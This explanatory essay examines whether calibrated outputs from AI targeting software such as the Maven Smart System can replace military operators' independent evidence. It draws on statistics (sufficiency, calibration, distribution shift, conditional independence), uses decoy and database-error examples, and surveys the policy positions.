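# Can Better Machine Outputs Replace Operators' Independent Access to the Situation?

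## What does a targeting operator see, and what is in dispute?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, checking that the attack is lawful and worth making, and assigning a weapon to it. Until recently, human analysts did all of the searching for targets by studying photographs, listening to intercepted radio traffic and reading reports from scouts and agents. Software now does much of the initial search. Computer-vision programs, which learn from labelled examples to find objects in pictures, search satellite and drone imagery for vehicles, weapons and buildings. Other programs rank the results and propose a weapon for each, but people still approve the strikes.

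People disagree about what targeting operators need to see. Everything the system passes to an operator is a *machine output*: a label, a score, a marked image, a summary or a recommendation. One view is that an operator who has only machine outputs cannot really judge a target, and needs some evidence that arrived by another route. The opposing view is that a good enough output, including how far it may be wrong and why, is all an operator needs to make a sound decision. Much depends on who the operator is and where in the process they work, so it helps to follow one target through it.

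### From sensor to strike

The US military does much of this work on one software platform, the Maven Smart System. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

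Suppose an enemy unit has parked a truck-mounted rocket launcher behind a row of warehouses. A satellite photographs the area, a drone films the road, and a receiver picks up radio traffic nearby. This stage is called collection, and nobody has to look at the data yet. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024. CSIS, citing industry sources, reports that the number has since risen significantly.

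Computer-vision models do the detection, searching satellite images or live drone video for the kinds of objects they were trained to recognize. The launcher appears on the operator's screen inside a yellow box drawn over the image or video.

An analyst then has to identify the object. Analysts must still review and validate the labels, which the platform makes quick. The analyst is probably closer to the original picture than anyone else in the chain, because the box lies on top of it. But a correct label identifies only the kind of object. Other sources have to establish whose launcher it is, whether it still works, and who lives in the building beside it.

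If the analyst accepts the label, the launcher can go onto a target list as a database record. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays a description of the procedure by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven helps fill the database by cross-referencing the military's classified records with open sources, which may include social media.

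In the review that follows, a specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with available munitions, a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes, and a plans directorate turns the database into a war plan. Maven has screens for matching targets with weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, while an algorithm ranks the candidates. ABC 17 News reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed in a Palantir video how the software moves potential targets into a "workflow" for leaders to consider.

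Finally, the operations staff send orders to the units that will strike. A Maven user can also order the strike from the same interface and then watch its effects through the same sensor feeds.

Neither CSIS nor Defense One describes what the lawyer or the commander has on screen when deciding. The lawyer and commander could presumably call up the imagery, since the platform puts all its sources on one map and lets users move between them, but they may not do so for each of several hundred targets. Authority probably increases along the chain while contact with the original evidence falls, with the analyst seeing a box on a picture and the commander seeing a record that an analyst has already accepted.

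Language models have added another layer. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US agency that handles satellite intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude filled this role in Maven in the first months of the 2026 war with Iran. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts, and does not say it recommends targets directly. Even so, an operator who asks such an assistant about a target reads one program's summary of other programs' outputs.

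### What the operator may receive

An operator can know a lot or very little about the launcher, depending on what the interface shows. The table is ordered from the least detailed output to the fullest evidence. The launcher entries are invented.

| What the operator receives | In the launcher's case | What the operator could catch with it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare label | "Rocket launcher" at a point on a map | A clash with something the operator already knows |
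| A label with a score | "Rocket launcher, 87%" | A weak detection |
| A cropped image | The label and a small picture of the truck | A plain mistake, such as a crane truck labelled as a launcher |
| A list of sources with dates | Satellite image, 14 days old; radio intercept, 2 days old; database entry, 6 years old | Stale or missing information |
| The full sensor feed | The whole image, or the hours of video around the detection | Anything outside the crop, such as families using the yard |
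| A report from someone on the ground | A scout who walked past the truck this morning | Errors common to all the overhead sensors, such as a convincing decoy |

The score in the second row is the simplest kind of *uncertainty output*, the part of a machine output that shows how far it may be wrong. Other kinds are a set of possible labels ("launcher or crane truck"), a warning that the picture is unlike those the model learned from, and an abstention, where the system declines to label the object. A score is useful only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the machine is right. Out of a hundred objects labelled as launchers at 90%, about ninety should be launchers. CSIS describes Maven's boxes, maps and ranked weapons in some detail but mentions no score beside the label. The software may well display one, but it has not been prominent in what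 the public has seen.

The list of dated sources shows the *provenance* of each piece of information, meaning where it came from, how old it is and what anyone has done to it since. Provenance matters most when the information was once correct but the situation has changed.

An operator who sees only a label can still catch a mistake if they have *side information*, relevant facts that the machine did not use. For example, an officer who knows that an allied unit moved its own launchers into the district last night can question the label without seeing any imagery.

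*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a typical battlefield tool that draws a box round an item and labels it with a category such as "building" or "vehicle", but only if the category is in its library. When no box appears, an operator may also wrongly assume that nothing is there. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without checking the other evidence available. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong label against the evidence of their own eyes.

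Operators do not always defer. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of possible threats, some labelled correctly, some falsely and some not at all. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the cadets fired. But the cadets could see the person and the rifle or camera for themselves, so the result cannot be applied to a commander who approves a database record.

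### Raw evidence and independent evidence

The operator does not become steadily more independent of the machine down the rows of the table, and much of the argument about human checking depends on this.

Suppose the launcher is an inflatable decoy. The operator doubts the label, opens the full satellite image and sees what looks like a launcher. The image is *raw evidence*, meaning sensor data or reports as they stood before the machine labelled or summarised them. But the machine searched the same image, and a decoy good enough to produce the false label will probably fool the operator too. A scout who walked past and saw the seams in the rubber gives the operator *independent access*, meaning evidence about the target that arrives by a route that doesn't share the machine's errors. The scout's report is a better check than the image, even though it may reach the operator as two typed lines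 and so be far less raw.

Opening the image could help the operator catch some of the machine's errors. If the machine had simply mislabelled a crane truck, a person looking at the same picture might well have noticed. But checking the raw data does little to help when the data themselves are misleading.

How much a check adds depends partly on *information overlap*, the share of the machine's evidence that the operator's own evidence already contains. The overlap may be total for the satellite image, while there is none for the scout. People who overlook this show *correlation neglect*: they treat two sources that share evidence as separate confirmations and become overconfident. A platform like Maven makes this mistake easy. It conveniently puts every source on one map, so the source an operator opens as a check may be one the software has already used.

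### The positions

On the access position, approval without independent access is not judgment. The best argument for this concerns an operator who has only a label and a score. That operator should sensibly approve above some threshold and refuse below it, which software can do without help. A person adds something only by bringing in information the machine lacked. The score can't replace that information because it comes from the same data as the label. If those data are stale or deceptive, the label will be wrong and the score may still be high. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, makes the related point that models can still produce confident but incorrect outputs. It adds that the usual tests of these models do not adequately assess how people work with them under stress.

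Supporters of the outputs position reply that nobody sees a battlefield directly. A drone feed is a processed signal, and a scout's report is one tired person's opinion of something seen at a distance. They argue that the decision needs to be right, and that forces can measure a machine's error rate over thousands of cases but can't do the same for an officer's hunch. If the output already contains everything in the evidence that bears on the decision, looking at the evidence adds only a chance to misread it. Checking also takes time, and a person sent to look may be killed.

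There is also more material than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before they had such tools, his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Task & Purpose reported that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. This is a strong reason to let machines search, but a weaker reason to let operators approve the results without a check, because under the access position, operators would recheck only what the machine has put forward.

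CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," which is close to the outputs position. It bases this conclusion on the interface letting people validate the labels, and reports no error rates. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia reduced harm.

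A middle position would require independent access for only some targets, and a bill now before the US House of Representatives roughly does this. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members introduced it in July. For the first five years after enactment, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence systems. The exemption makes sense because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to decide, while a strike on a warehouse can usually wait. The sponsors seem to be counting on machines earning more trust within the five years, or at least on Congress knowing more by then. The wording has a weakness, though, because a non-AI source need not be independent. A six-year-old database entry typed by a person would qualify, and the machine may have produced the target from that same entry.

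All three camps can claim to support *meaningful human control*, the disputed standard that people must know enough about a use of force, and have enough power over it, to be answerable for it. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to ensure that a human operator approves each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." Few people in any camp would object to that requirement, but they disagree about which information is enough and whether the law already settles the question.

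### Why the question has sharpened

When detectors were poor, operators obviously had to check them. Machine perception has since improved, and forces have built their routines around it. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite imagery now receive it in minutes with the detections already marked, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and every US combatant command uses Maven. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026, it had more than 100,000, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). As detectors get better, each check finds fewer mistakes and seems less worth the effort, so the pressure to stop checking grows. But the mistakes that remain may be the ones an operator cannot see in the output.

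The 2026 war with Iran made this a practical matter. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system. That rate, about one target every 86 seconds, gives an idea of how many independent checks a force would have to supply. It doesn't measure the time anyone spent on a target, because many teams work in parallel and staff can prepare target files long before a war. Smaller staffs also leave fewer people to look for a second source. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

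In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, answered such worries by saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguished in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Supporters of independent access doubt that a human signature is enough to keep AI in a supporting role. Their concern grew after an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, although CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that later reporting identified outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, as the likely cause.

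At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented a military command or a company that builds targeting software. Their warning concerned both speed and evidence, which need different remedies, because an operator who lacks either a second source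 or the time to open it still depends on the machine.

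## When is a machine's report as good as the evidence behind it?

Statisticians have known for about a century that a short summary can sometimes replace a large dataset with no loss. If a machine's report on a target is such a summary, an operator gains nothing by opening the imagery, and the outputs position is right. The result is exact, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet in a war.

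### Summaries that lose nothing

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased. The number of heads is just as useful for judging the bias as the full sequence of heads and tails. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*.

For a target, write T for its type (launcher or crane truck, say), X for the data the machine examined, and R for the machine's report. The report is sufficient for the type if

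P(T | X, R) = P(T | R)

This means that a person who has the report would not change their estimate of the type after seeing the data. A report of the true probability, R = P(T | X), always meets this condition. For example, if 90% is the true probability for each image that the machine scores at 90%, and not only the average for the group, the operator's estimate stays at 90% whichever of those images they open.

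In *Comparison of Experiments*, the mathematician David Blackwell (1951) extended the idea from estimates to decisions, treating any source of evidence as an experiment. Source A is at least as informative as source B if a person with A can match the results of a person with B in every decision, however serious each kind of mistake is. Blackwell proved that A meets this standard whenever someone could imitate B by adding random noise to A, without knowing the truth. He also proved that the relative likelihoods are as good as the data for every decision. In the launcher's case, these compare how probable the data would be if the object were a launcher with how probable they would be if it were a crane truck.

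Commanders who weigh mistakes differently, such as one who fears missing a launcher more than hitting a family and one who fears the reverse, could both decide as well from the likelihoods as from the data. A label alone is much less useful to them. If the software prints "launcher" whenever the probability is above 70%, a commander who would strike only above 95% can't tell a 71% detection from a 99% one.

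Many pairs of sources can't be ranked, because each is better for some decisions. For questions with two possible answers, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that sources can be compared by their rates of false alarms and misses. So a force could test whether its analysts get more from the image than the score provides. Analysts with the image would have to miss fewer launchers than the score does at some rate of false alarms.

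Processing also cannot create information about the target. If the report R depends on the target T only through the data X, then I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal when the report is sufficient. A language model's summary of other programs' outputs can contain at most as much information about the target as those outputs do.

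The ceiling applies to an ideal reader, so it supports opening the data less strongly than it seems to. Many officers can't interpret a radar image, and a report that holds less information than the image may still leave them better informed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate what evidence could add from what a real reader gains from it. They calculate the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get from the existing outputs or decisions, then the best payoff with some further evidence added. The difference is the most that the further evidence could add. If it is zero for an image, nobody can improve on the machine's output by looking at the image. If it is large, looking could help, though a tired analyst may not benefit.

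In an actual strike, the report can replace the data only if the model is right, the conditions match those it learned from, and the operator knows nothing relevant that the machine left out. The probability must also answer the question on which the strike depends, and nobody can be deceiving the sensor.

### Calibrated scores can still leave things out

Nobody can directly check whether a model gives the true probability for each image, because each object either is a launcher or isn't. Developers can check calibration, but that is a much weaker property. If half the vehicles in a district are launchers, a program that scores every vehicle at 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish launchers from other vehicles. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models for satellite and aerial imagery. Less extreme cases are probably common.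 A group of images scored at 90% may mix sharp ones that deserve 99% with murky ones that deserve 60%, and an operator who looked at them could tell them apart.

Calibration is still worth having, and developers have several ways to improve it. The simplest is temperature scaling. A neural network gives each possible label k a raw score z_k, and a formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

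p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature, τ, is the number that the network's raw scores are divided by, and it is 1 in an uncorrected network. Developers run the network on labelled images it did not learn from and choose the τ that brings its confidence closest to its accuracy. With two labels and raw scores of 3 and 0, the network's confidence in its preferred label is 95% when τ is 1 and 82% when τ is 2. Changing τ never changes the order of the labels, so the network makes the same mistakes, but its confidence better matches how often it is right. Developers can also train several networks separately and average their probabilities. This method, called an ensemble, lowers the confidence wherever the networks disagree.

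A prediction set replaces the single label with a list. The usual method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

- A developer runs the network on, say, 999 labelled images and notes the probability it gave to the correct label each time.
- The developer ranks those 999 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 900th as a cut-off.
- For a new image, the list contains every label whose probability reaches the cut-off.

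A sharp image might produce only "launcher", and a blurred one "launcher, crane truck or fuel tanker". The list will contain the right label at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor. This strong guarantee makes prediction sets attractive for the outputs position, but it requires the new images to come from the same mix as the 999. The 90% is also an average, so the rate could be 97% on open roads and 60% in towns. The list also cannot contain a kind of object that the developers left out of the model's library.

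### When the battlefield differs from the training data

A score can become inaccurate when targets become rarer, even if every image looks just as it did in training. Suppose a detector flags 95% of hostile launchers and 5% of harmless trucks. In a border district with 2,000 vehicles, half of them hostile, it flags 950 launchers and 50 trucks, so a flag is right 95% of the time. A nearby city also has 2,000 vehicles, but only one in twenty is hostile. There the detector flags 95 of the 100 launchers and 95 of the 1,900 trucks, so a flag is right half the time. An operator in the city who sees "95%" on the screen is seeing the border district's figure, which is too high for the city.

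The operator could open the images, but correcting the arithmetic is easier. In both places, a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 19 (95% divided by 5%). Even odds become 19 to 1 at the border, and odds of 1 to 19 become even in the city. The multiplier is a relative likelihood of the kind in Blackwell's proof, so an output in this form would still work in the city if somebody knew how common hostile vehicles were there. The image doesn't show how common they are, and their share changes during a campaign, because each launcher a force destroys leaves trucks as a larger share of the remaining vehicles.

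Confidence scores are harder to correct when the images themselves have changed. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on simulated cloud and other degradation. One of their measures was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On two sets of ordinary colour images, models trained on satellite and aerial imagery had an average error of 0.023 in clear conditions and 0.44, or 44 percentage points, under heavy cloud. Models trained on everyday photographs started at about the same level but rose only to 0.25, so specialised training did not keep the scores reliable under cloud.

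Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the damage. A third method, based on a statistical tool called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also let the models abstain when their confidence was low. The models almost never abstained under the heaviest cloud, even though only 15% of their labels were correct on average. The study did not test prediction sets, but these would also lose their guarantee, because cloudy images do not come from the same mix as clear ones.

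A person who opened one of these images would presumably see the cloud at once. That is a good argument for giving operators the picture, although a separate program that detects cloud could supply the same warning. Defenders of the outputs position can give a similar answer for every hazard that developers have thought of. Many developers don't seem to have thought about calibration. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for overhead imagery and found none that reported a measure of calibration. Military developers may have better figures that they do not publish.

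To catch hazards that nobody has listed, developers can try to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software uses the network's confidence or its internal measurements to compare a new image with the training images, and warns the operator if the new image differs too much. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested several such methods in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on another, using only the kinds of scene found in both. Accuracy fell from 98% to 84% for the smallest network and from 99% to 91% for the largest.

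The warnings for single images were poor. When Almansour and Tonguz set the methods to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the methods also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones. If one image in ten were unfamiliar, an operator would get about 860 warnings for every 1,000 images. Only 95 of those would be right, so most people would soon ignore the warnings.

Tests on batches of 16 to 64 images did better, and generally improved as the batches grew. A headquarters could use them to learn that this week's imagery no longer resembles the model's training data, and perhaps stop using the model. They are less useful to an operator looking at one launcher, because a batch can look normal even when one image in it is strange. The images also showed civilian scenes, and the task was to classify whole images, which is different from finding a vehicle in one.

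Low confidence is also an unreliable guide to error in other fields. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and to human volunteers. They used each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The volunteers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

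Some newer methods are more reliable when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) covers the detection of objects in three dimensions with cameras and laser scanners, for uses such as driverless vehicles. Standard corrections to confidence scores failed to adapt when conditions changed. The paper's method adjusts confidence according to how densely training examples cluster around objects like the new one, and it did consistently better in both familiar and changed conditions. Someone would still have to show that it works on overhead images, where objects are small and the views are different. For now, a confidence score on an overhead image deserves trust mainly in conditions where someone has recently checked it.

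### What the operator knows and the machine does not

Suppose next that the model is right and the conditions are familiar. The machine scores a walled compound as 90% likely to be military, which is odds of 9 to 1. The operator has a current image that the machine never used, showing market stalls and shoppers in the yard. Such a scene is 50 times more likely if the site is civilian than if it is military. The odds that the site is military therefore fall to 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%. The machine's 90% may still have been exactly right for the data it had.

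If the machine had already used that image, the 90% would take the shoppers into account, and the operator should not change it. Dividing by 50 again would count the same evidence twice, which is correlation neglect, and the operator would then reject a target that was 90% likely to be military. A screen that shows only "90%" looks the same in both cases, so the operator needs to know what evidence the machine used to decide whether to change the score.

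An operator with independent access to the situation does not necessarily need the machine's own imagery as well. Blackwell proved that if source A is sufficient for source B, then A plus a third source is sufficient for B plus that same source, as long as the third source is independent of both A and B once the truth is fixed. A sufficient score plus an independent image of the market is therefore as good as all the machine's data plus that image. This supports the demand for independent access but gives no reason to demand the raw evidence too.

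Operators need the raw evidence when their own knowledge changes what the picture means. Suppose allied trucks all carry the same painted mark, either a stripe or a circle, and the mark changes every day. The enemy has captured some trucks and paints one of the two marks on each at random. Allied and enemy trucks are equally common. A machine with no record of the day's mark can't use the paint to tell them apart, so it correctly gives every truck a 50% chance of being allied.

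An operator who knows that today's mark is the stripe can do better than the score alone by looking at the picture. A truck with a circle must be the enemy's, and a truck with a stripe is allied two times in three. This operator would be right half the time with only the score and three times in four with the picture. By Guo and colleagues' measure, the picture adds 25 percentage points to this operator's accuracy, even though the machine has already searched it.

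*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that useful assistance depends on the joint value of the machine's information and the person's. If a detector does better on a benchmark by getting better at things the operator already knew, the improvement would add little to the decision.

Even when a machine's confidence is perfectly calibrated, an operator may not be able to make the best use of it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied a person who forms a confidence level, sees the machine's confidence and then decides yes or no. They assumed that a rational person follows a monotone rule, meaning that higher confidence, whether the person's or the machine's, never makes the person less willing to say yes. They proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the machine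 is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence also rises with the truth on average, yet every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule.

The table adapts a small example from their proof to targeting. The cells give the true chance that the object is a launcher, with 10% and 90% as illustrative values. The six combinations with a percentage are equally common, and the others never occur.

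| Operator's own confidence | Machine score 37% | Machine score 50% | Machine score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | – | – |
| Medium | 10% | 90% | – |
| High | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Each column's average equals the machine's score, apart from rounding, so the machine is perfectly calibrated. The operator's confidence is a fair guide too, because the row averages rise from 10% to 50% to 63%. But when the score is 50%, the object is probably a launcher if the operator has medium confidence and probably not if the operator is very confident. The best rule would therefore approve the medium case and refuse the high one, which no sensible officer would do. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule is right 90% of the time and the best monotone rule only 77%.

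A pattern like this could arise if real launchers sit half hidden under nets while decoys stand in the open, where they look perfect to a person but the machine rates them as doubtful. This is possible because calibration holds on average across operators' levels of confidence but may fail at each level. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that this can happen even if the machine gives the true probability for its own data, because the person's confidence may reflect facts outside those data.

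They also proved that a remedy exists. If developers calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, a technique called multicalibration, some monotone rule will be close to the best possible. The software would have to record the operator's confidence before showing the score, and the developers would need enough past cases with known answers at every confidence level. The remedy makes sense only for operators who have looked at some evidence, because someone who has seen only the score has no separate opinion to report.

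The data that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined fit the theory but don't prove that the remedy works. People with the machine's help beat the machine alone in only one of four everyday classification tasks, the one with the fewest conflicts of the kind in the table.

In a sequel, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) asked how quickly someone could learn when to trust the machine. They measured regret, the total loss compared with following the best rule from the start. In general, the learner has to find the right response to every pairing of human and machine confidence. With 4 levels of human confidence, 10 levels of machine confidence and T decisions, the unavoidable regret in the worst case grows with √(4 × 10 × T). If the two kinds of confidence are perfectly aligned, so that higher confidence on either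 side never goes with a lower chance of a yes, the learner needs only one cut-off in machine confidence for each human level. The regret then grows no faster than √(4 × T × log T), however many levels the machine's score has.

The learner in this proof always finds out the truth afterwards, whatever the decision was. Corvelo Benz and colleagues say this isn't so for some decisions, such as loans, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Targeting is probably more like lending. If an operator refuses a target, often nobody will establish what it was, and a strike may destroy the evidence. Operators may therefore work with a system for years without learning which of its scores to doubt.

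### Testing whether people add anything

A force could also test whether its analysts have useful side information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse, and the test checked whether the doctors knew anything relevant beyond those nine.

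The test pairs patients who have the same nine facts and swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair. Swapping should usually make the record worse if the doctors have further information, and should do as much good as harm if they don't. Among 1,000 such pairs, it made the record worse in 42 and better in 2. The chance of a result this lopsided without extra information is about one in a thousand or less. The doctors could have learned things from talking to patients that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient took blood thinners.

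These same doctors did worse than the score on simple accuracy. Across 3,617 patients, their decisions were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. This was partly because the doctors were cautious. They missed only about 1% of the patients who needed care, while the rule missed 27%. Comparing error rates is still a poor way to settle the dispute, because people can be less accurate than a machine and know things that would improve its answer.

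The targeting version would pair detections with the same score and swap the analysts' verdicts. It would need reliable knowledge of what each object turned out to be, which forces often lack. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because the analysts might have had a separate source or might have read the same image better than the machine did. Telling these explanations apart would require matching the images themselves, and Alur and colleagues warn that their method does not extend naturally to data with so many dimensions.

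*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a related test to college advisers. It adds that passing the test is necessary for expert judgment but does not prove that the experts improved anyone's outcome. So even after a clear pass, a force would still need to find out whether its analysts' interventions led to better strikes.

### A correct answer to a different question

A report is sufficient only for a particular question. A machine may give the true probability that an object is a truck of type X, while the commander needs to know whether it is a lawful target. Write L for "lawful target". Then

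P(L | X) = Σ_t P(L | T = t, X) × P(T = t | X)

where the sum runs over the possible types t. The machine's report supplies only the last factor, the probability of each type. The other factor is the chance that the target is lawful given its type and everything else in the data, such as families in the yard. A report can be perfectly sufficient for the type of truck and still drop all of that.

Supporters of the outputs position can reply that the machine should report more, such as the number of people in view or an estimate of when someone last moved the truck. But each addition needs its own calibration, and developers have to decide in advance what the software will report. An operator with the full image can notice something they didn't include.

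Estimating whether a strike is lawful would be harder still for the machine. Calibration compares scores with known answers, but experts who agree on all the facts of a strike may still disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Developers could train a program to predict what a panel of lawyers would decide, but even if it did so very well, its probability would describe the lawyers' opinions rather than whether the strike was lawful.

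### When someone is deceiving the sensor

The remaining condition is that nobody has arranged the data to mislead. An enemy who knows how the machine works can choose what data it receives, so the machine's past record is a poor guide to whether its current report is correct. The methods for detecting unfamiliar images are unlikely to help, because a good decoy looks as familiar as possible.

Suppose the enemy puts out three inflatable launchers for every real one, and the two look the same even in a sharp satellite image. A model trained on images without decoys might give each one a 95% probability of being real, when the true probability is 25%. Once the developers learn about the decoys, they can correct the score, and it will again be a sufficient statistic. But 25% is far too low for a strike, and better processing of the same image won't raise it.

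Another kind of evidence can. Suppose a heat sensor is 20 times as likely to give a certain reading for a real engine as for an inflatable. If it gives that reading for one of the launchers, the odds that the launcher is real rise from 1 to 3 to 20 to 3, or a probability of about 87%.

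## What makes a second source of evidence independent?

The heat reading in the last example helps so much because a decoy that looks right in a photograph is no more likely than any other decoy to be warm. An enemy who puts a small heater in each inflatable removes this independence. The heat sensor still works, but it is now wrong about the same objects as the camera.

Statisticians call the property that the heaters destroy *conditional independence*. Write T for what the object really is, and A and B for the reports from two channels. The channels are conditionally independent if

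P(A, B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T)

Two channels are independent if, among harmless trucks, a false alarm on one does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. Likewise, among real launchers, a miss on one must not make a miss on the other more likely. The condition has to hold separately for trucks and for launchers, since two good channels will often agree simply because both are right.

### What agreement is worth

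In the city from the previous section, the detector flags 95 of the 100 launchers and 95 of the 1,900 trucks. Suppose the force adds a second channel with the same error rates and considers only the vehicles that both channels flag.

If the channels are independent, the new one will also flag about 90 of the 95 launchers but only about 5 of the 95 trucks. If it makes exactly the same errors as the detector, it will flag the same 190 vehicles and the force will learn nothing from it. In an intermediate case, half of each channel's errors might have a common cause, such as a tarpaulin that leads both channels to classify a truck as a launcher.

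| Errors the channels share | Launchers that both flag | Trucks that both flag | Chance that a vehicle they both flag is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Half | 93 | 49 | 66% |
| All | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Sharing half the errors removes nearly two-thirds of the gain. If the force added a hundred more channels with the same weakness and took the majority verdict, the 66% would rise only to about 67%, because the tarpaulins would still cause errors in all of them at once.

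An officer can't tell from a single agreement which row of the table applies, but how often the channels disagree gives a clue. Independent channels with these error rates would disagree on 190 of the 2,000 vehicles, and channels that share half their errors would disagree on 97. Unless both are nearly perfect, a channel that almost never contradicts the detector is probably adding very little, however reassuring the agreement may seem.

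### How two channels come to share errors

The next table sets six causes of shared error against four things an operator might use as a check.

| Why both channels err | Raw imagery | Another algorithm | Signals intercept | Ground report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensor (cloud, glare, an old picture) | Shares the error if it is the same picture | Shares the error if it uses the same picture | Escapes | Escapes |
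| Same database (an outdated entry for a building) | Escapes in part, since a new picture may not reveal the building's use | Shares the error if it uses the entry | Escapes, unless analysts rely on the entry to identify the transmitter | Escapes, unless the scout relies on the entry |
| Same model or training data | Escapes in part | Shares some errors | Escapes, unless the same model translates it | Escapes, unless the same model summarises it |
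| Same processing (wrong coordinates, a wrong date) | Escapes only if it comes from before the faulty step | Usually shares the error | Escapes until software merges it with the rest | Escapes until software merges it with the rest |
| Same deception (a decoy, a faked picture) | Usually shares the error | Usually shares the error | Escapes, unless the enemy also fakes radio traffic | Usually escapes at close range |
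| Checker has seen the machine's answer | Shares the error | Escapes, unless it takes that answer as an input | Escapes in part, since an analyst must interpret it | Escapes, unless someone told the scout what to expect |

Raw imagery gives the least protection against bad sensors and deception, which is awkward for supporters of independent access who ask mainly for imagery. The ground report gives the most, but an independent source can still be inaccurate. For example, an informant who guesses is independent of the satellite but doesn't provide useful evidence.

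Two channels can also fail together when they have nothing obvious in common, because some objects are hard to identify by any method. A radar program, a camera program and a sergeant may all misidentify a crane truck with its boom folded, even if none of them relied on another's answer.

### Second opinions from software

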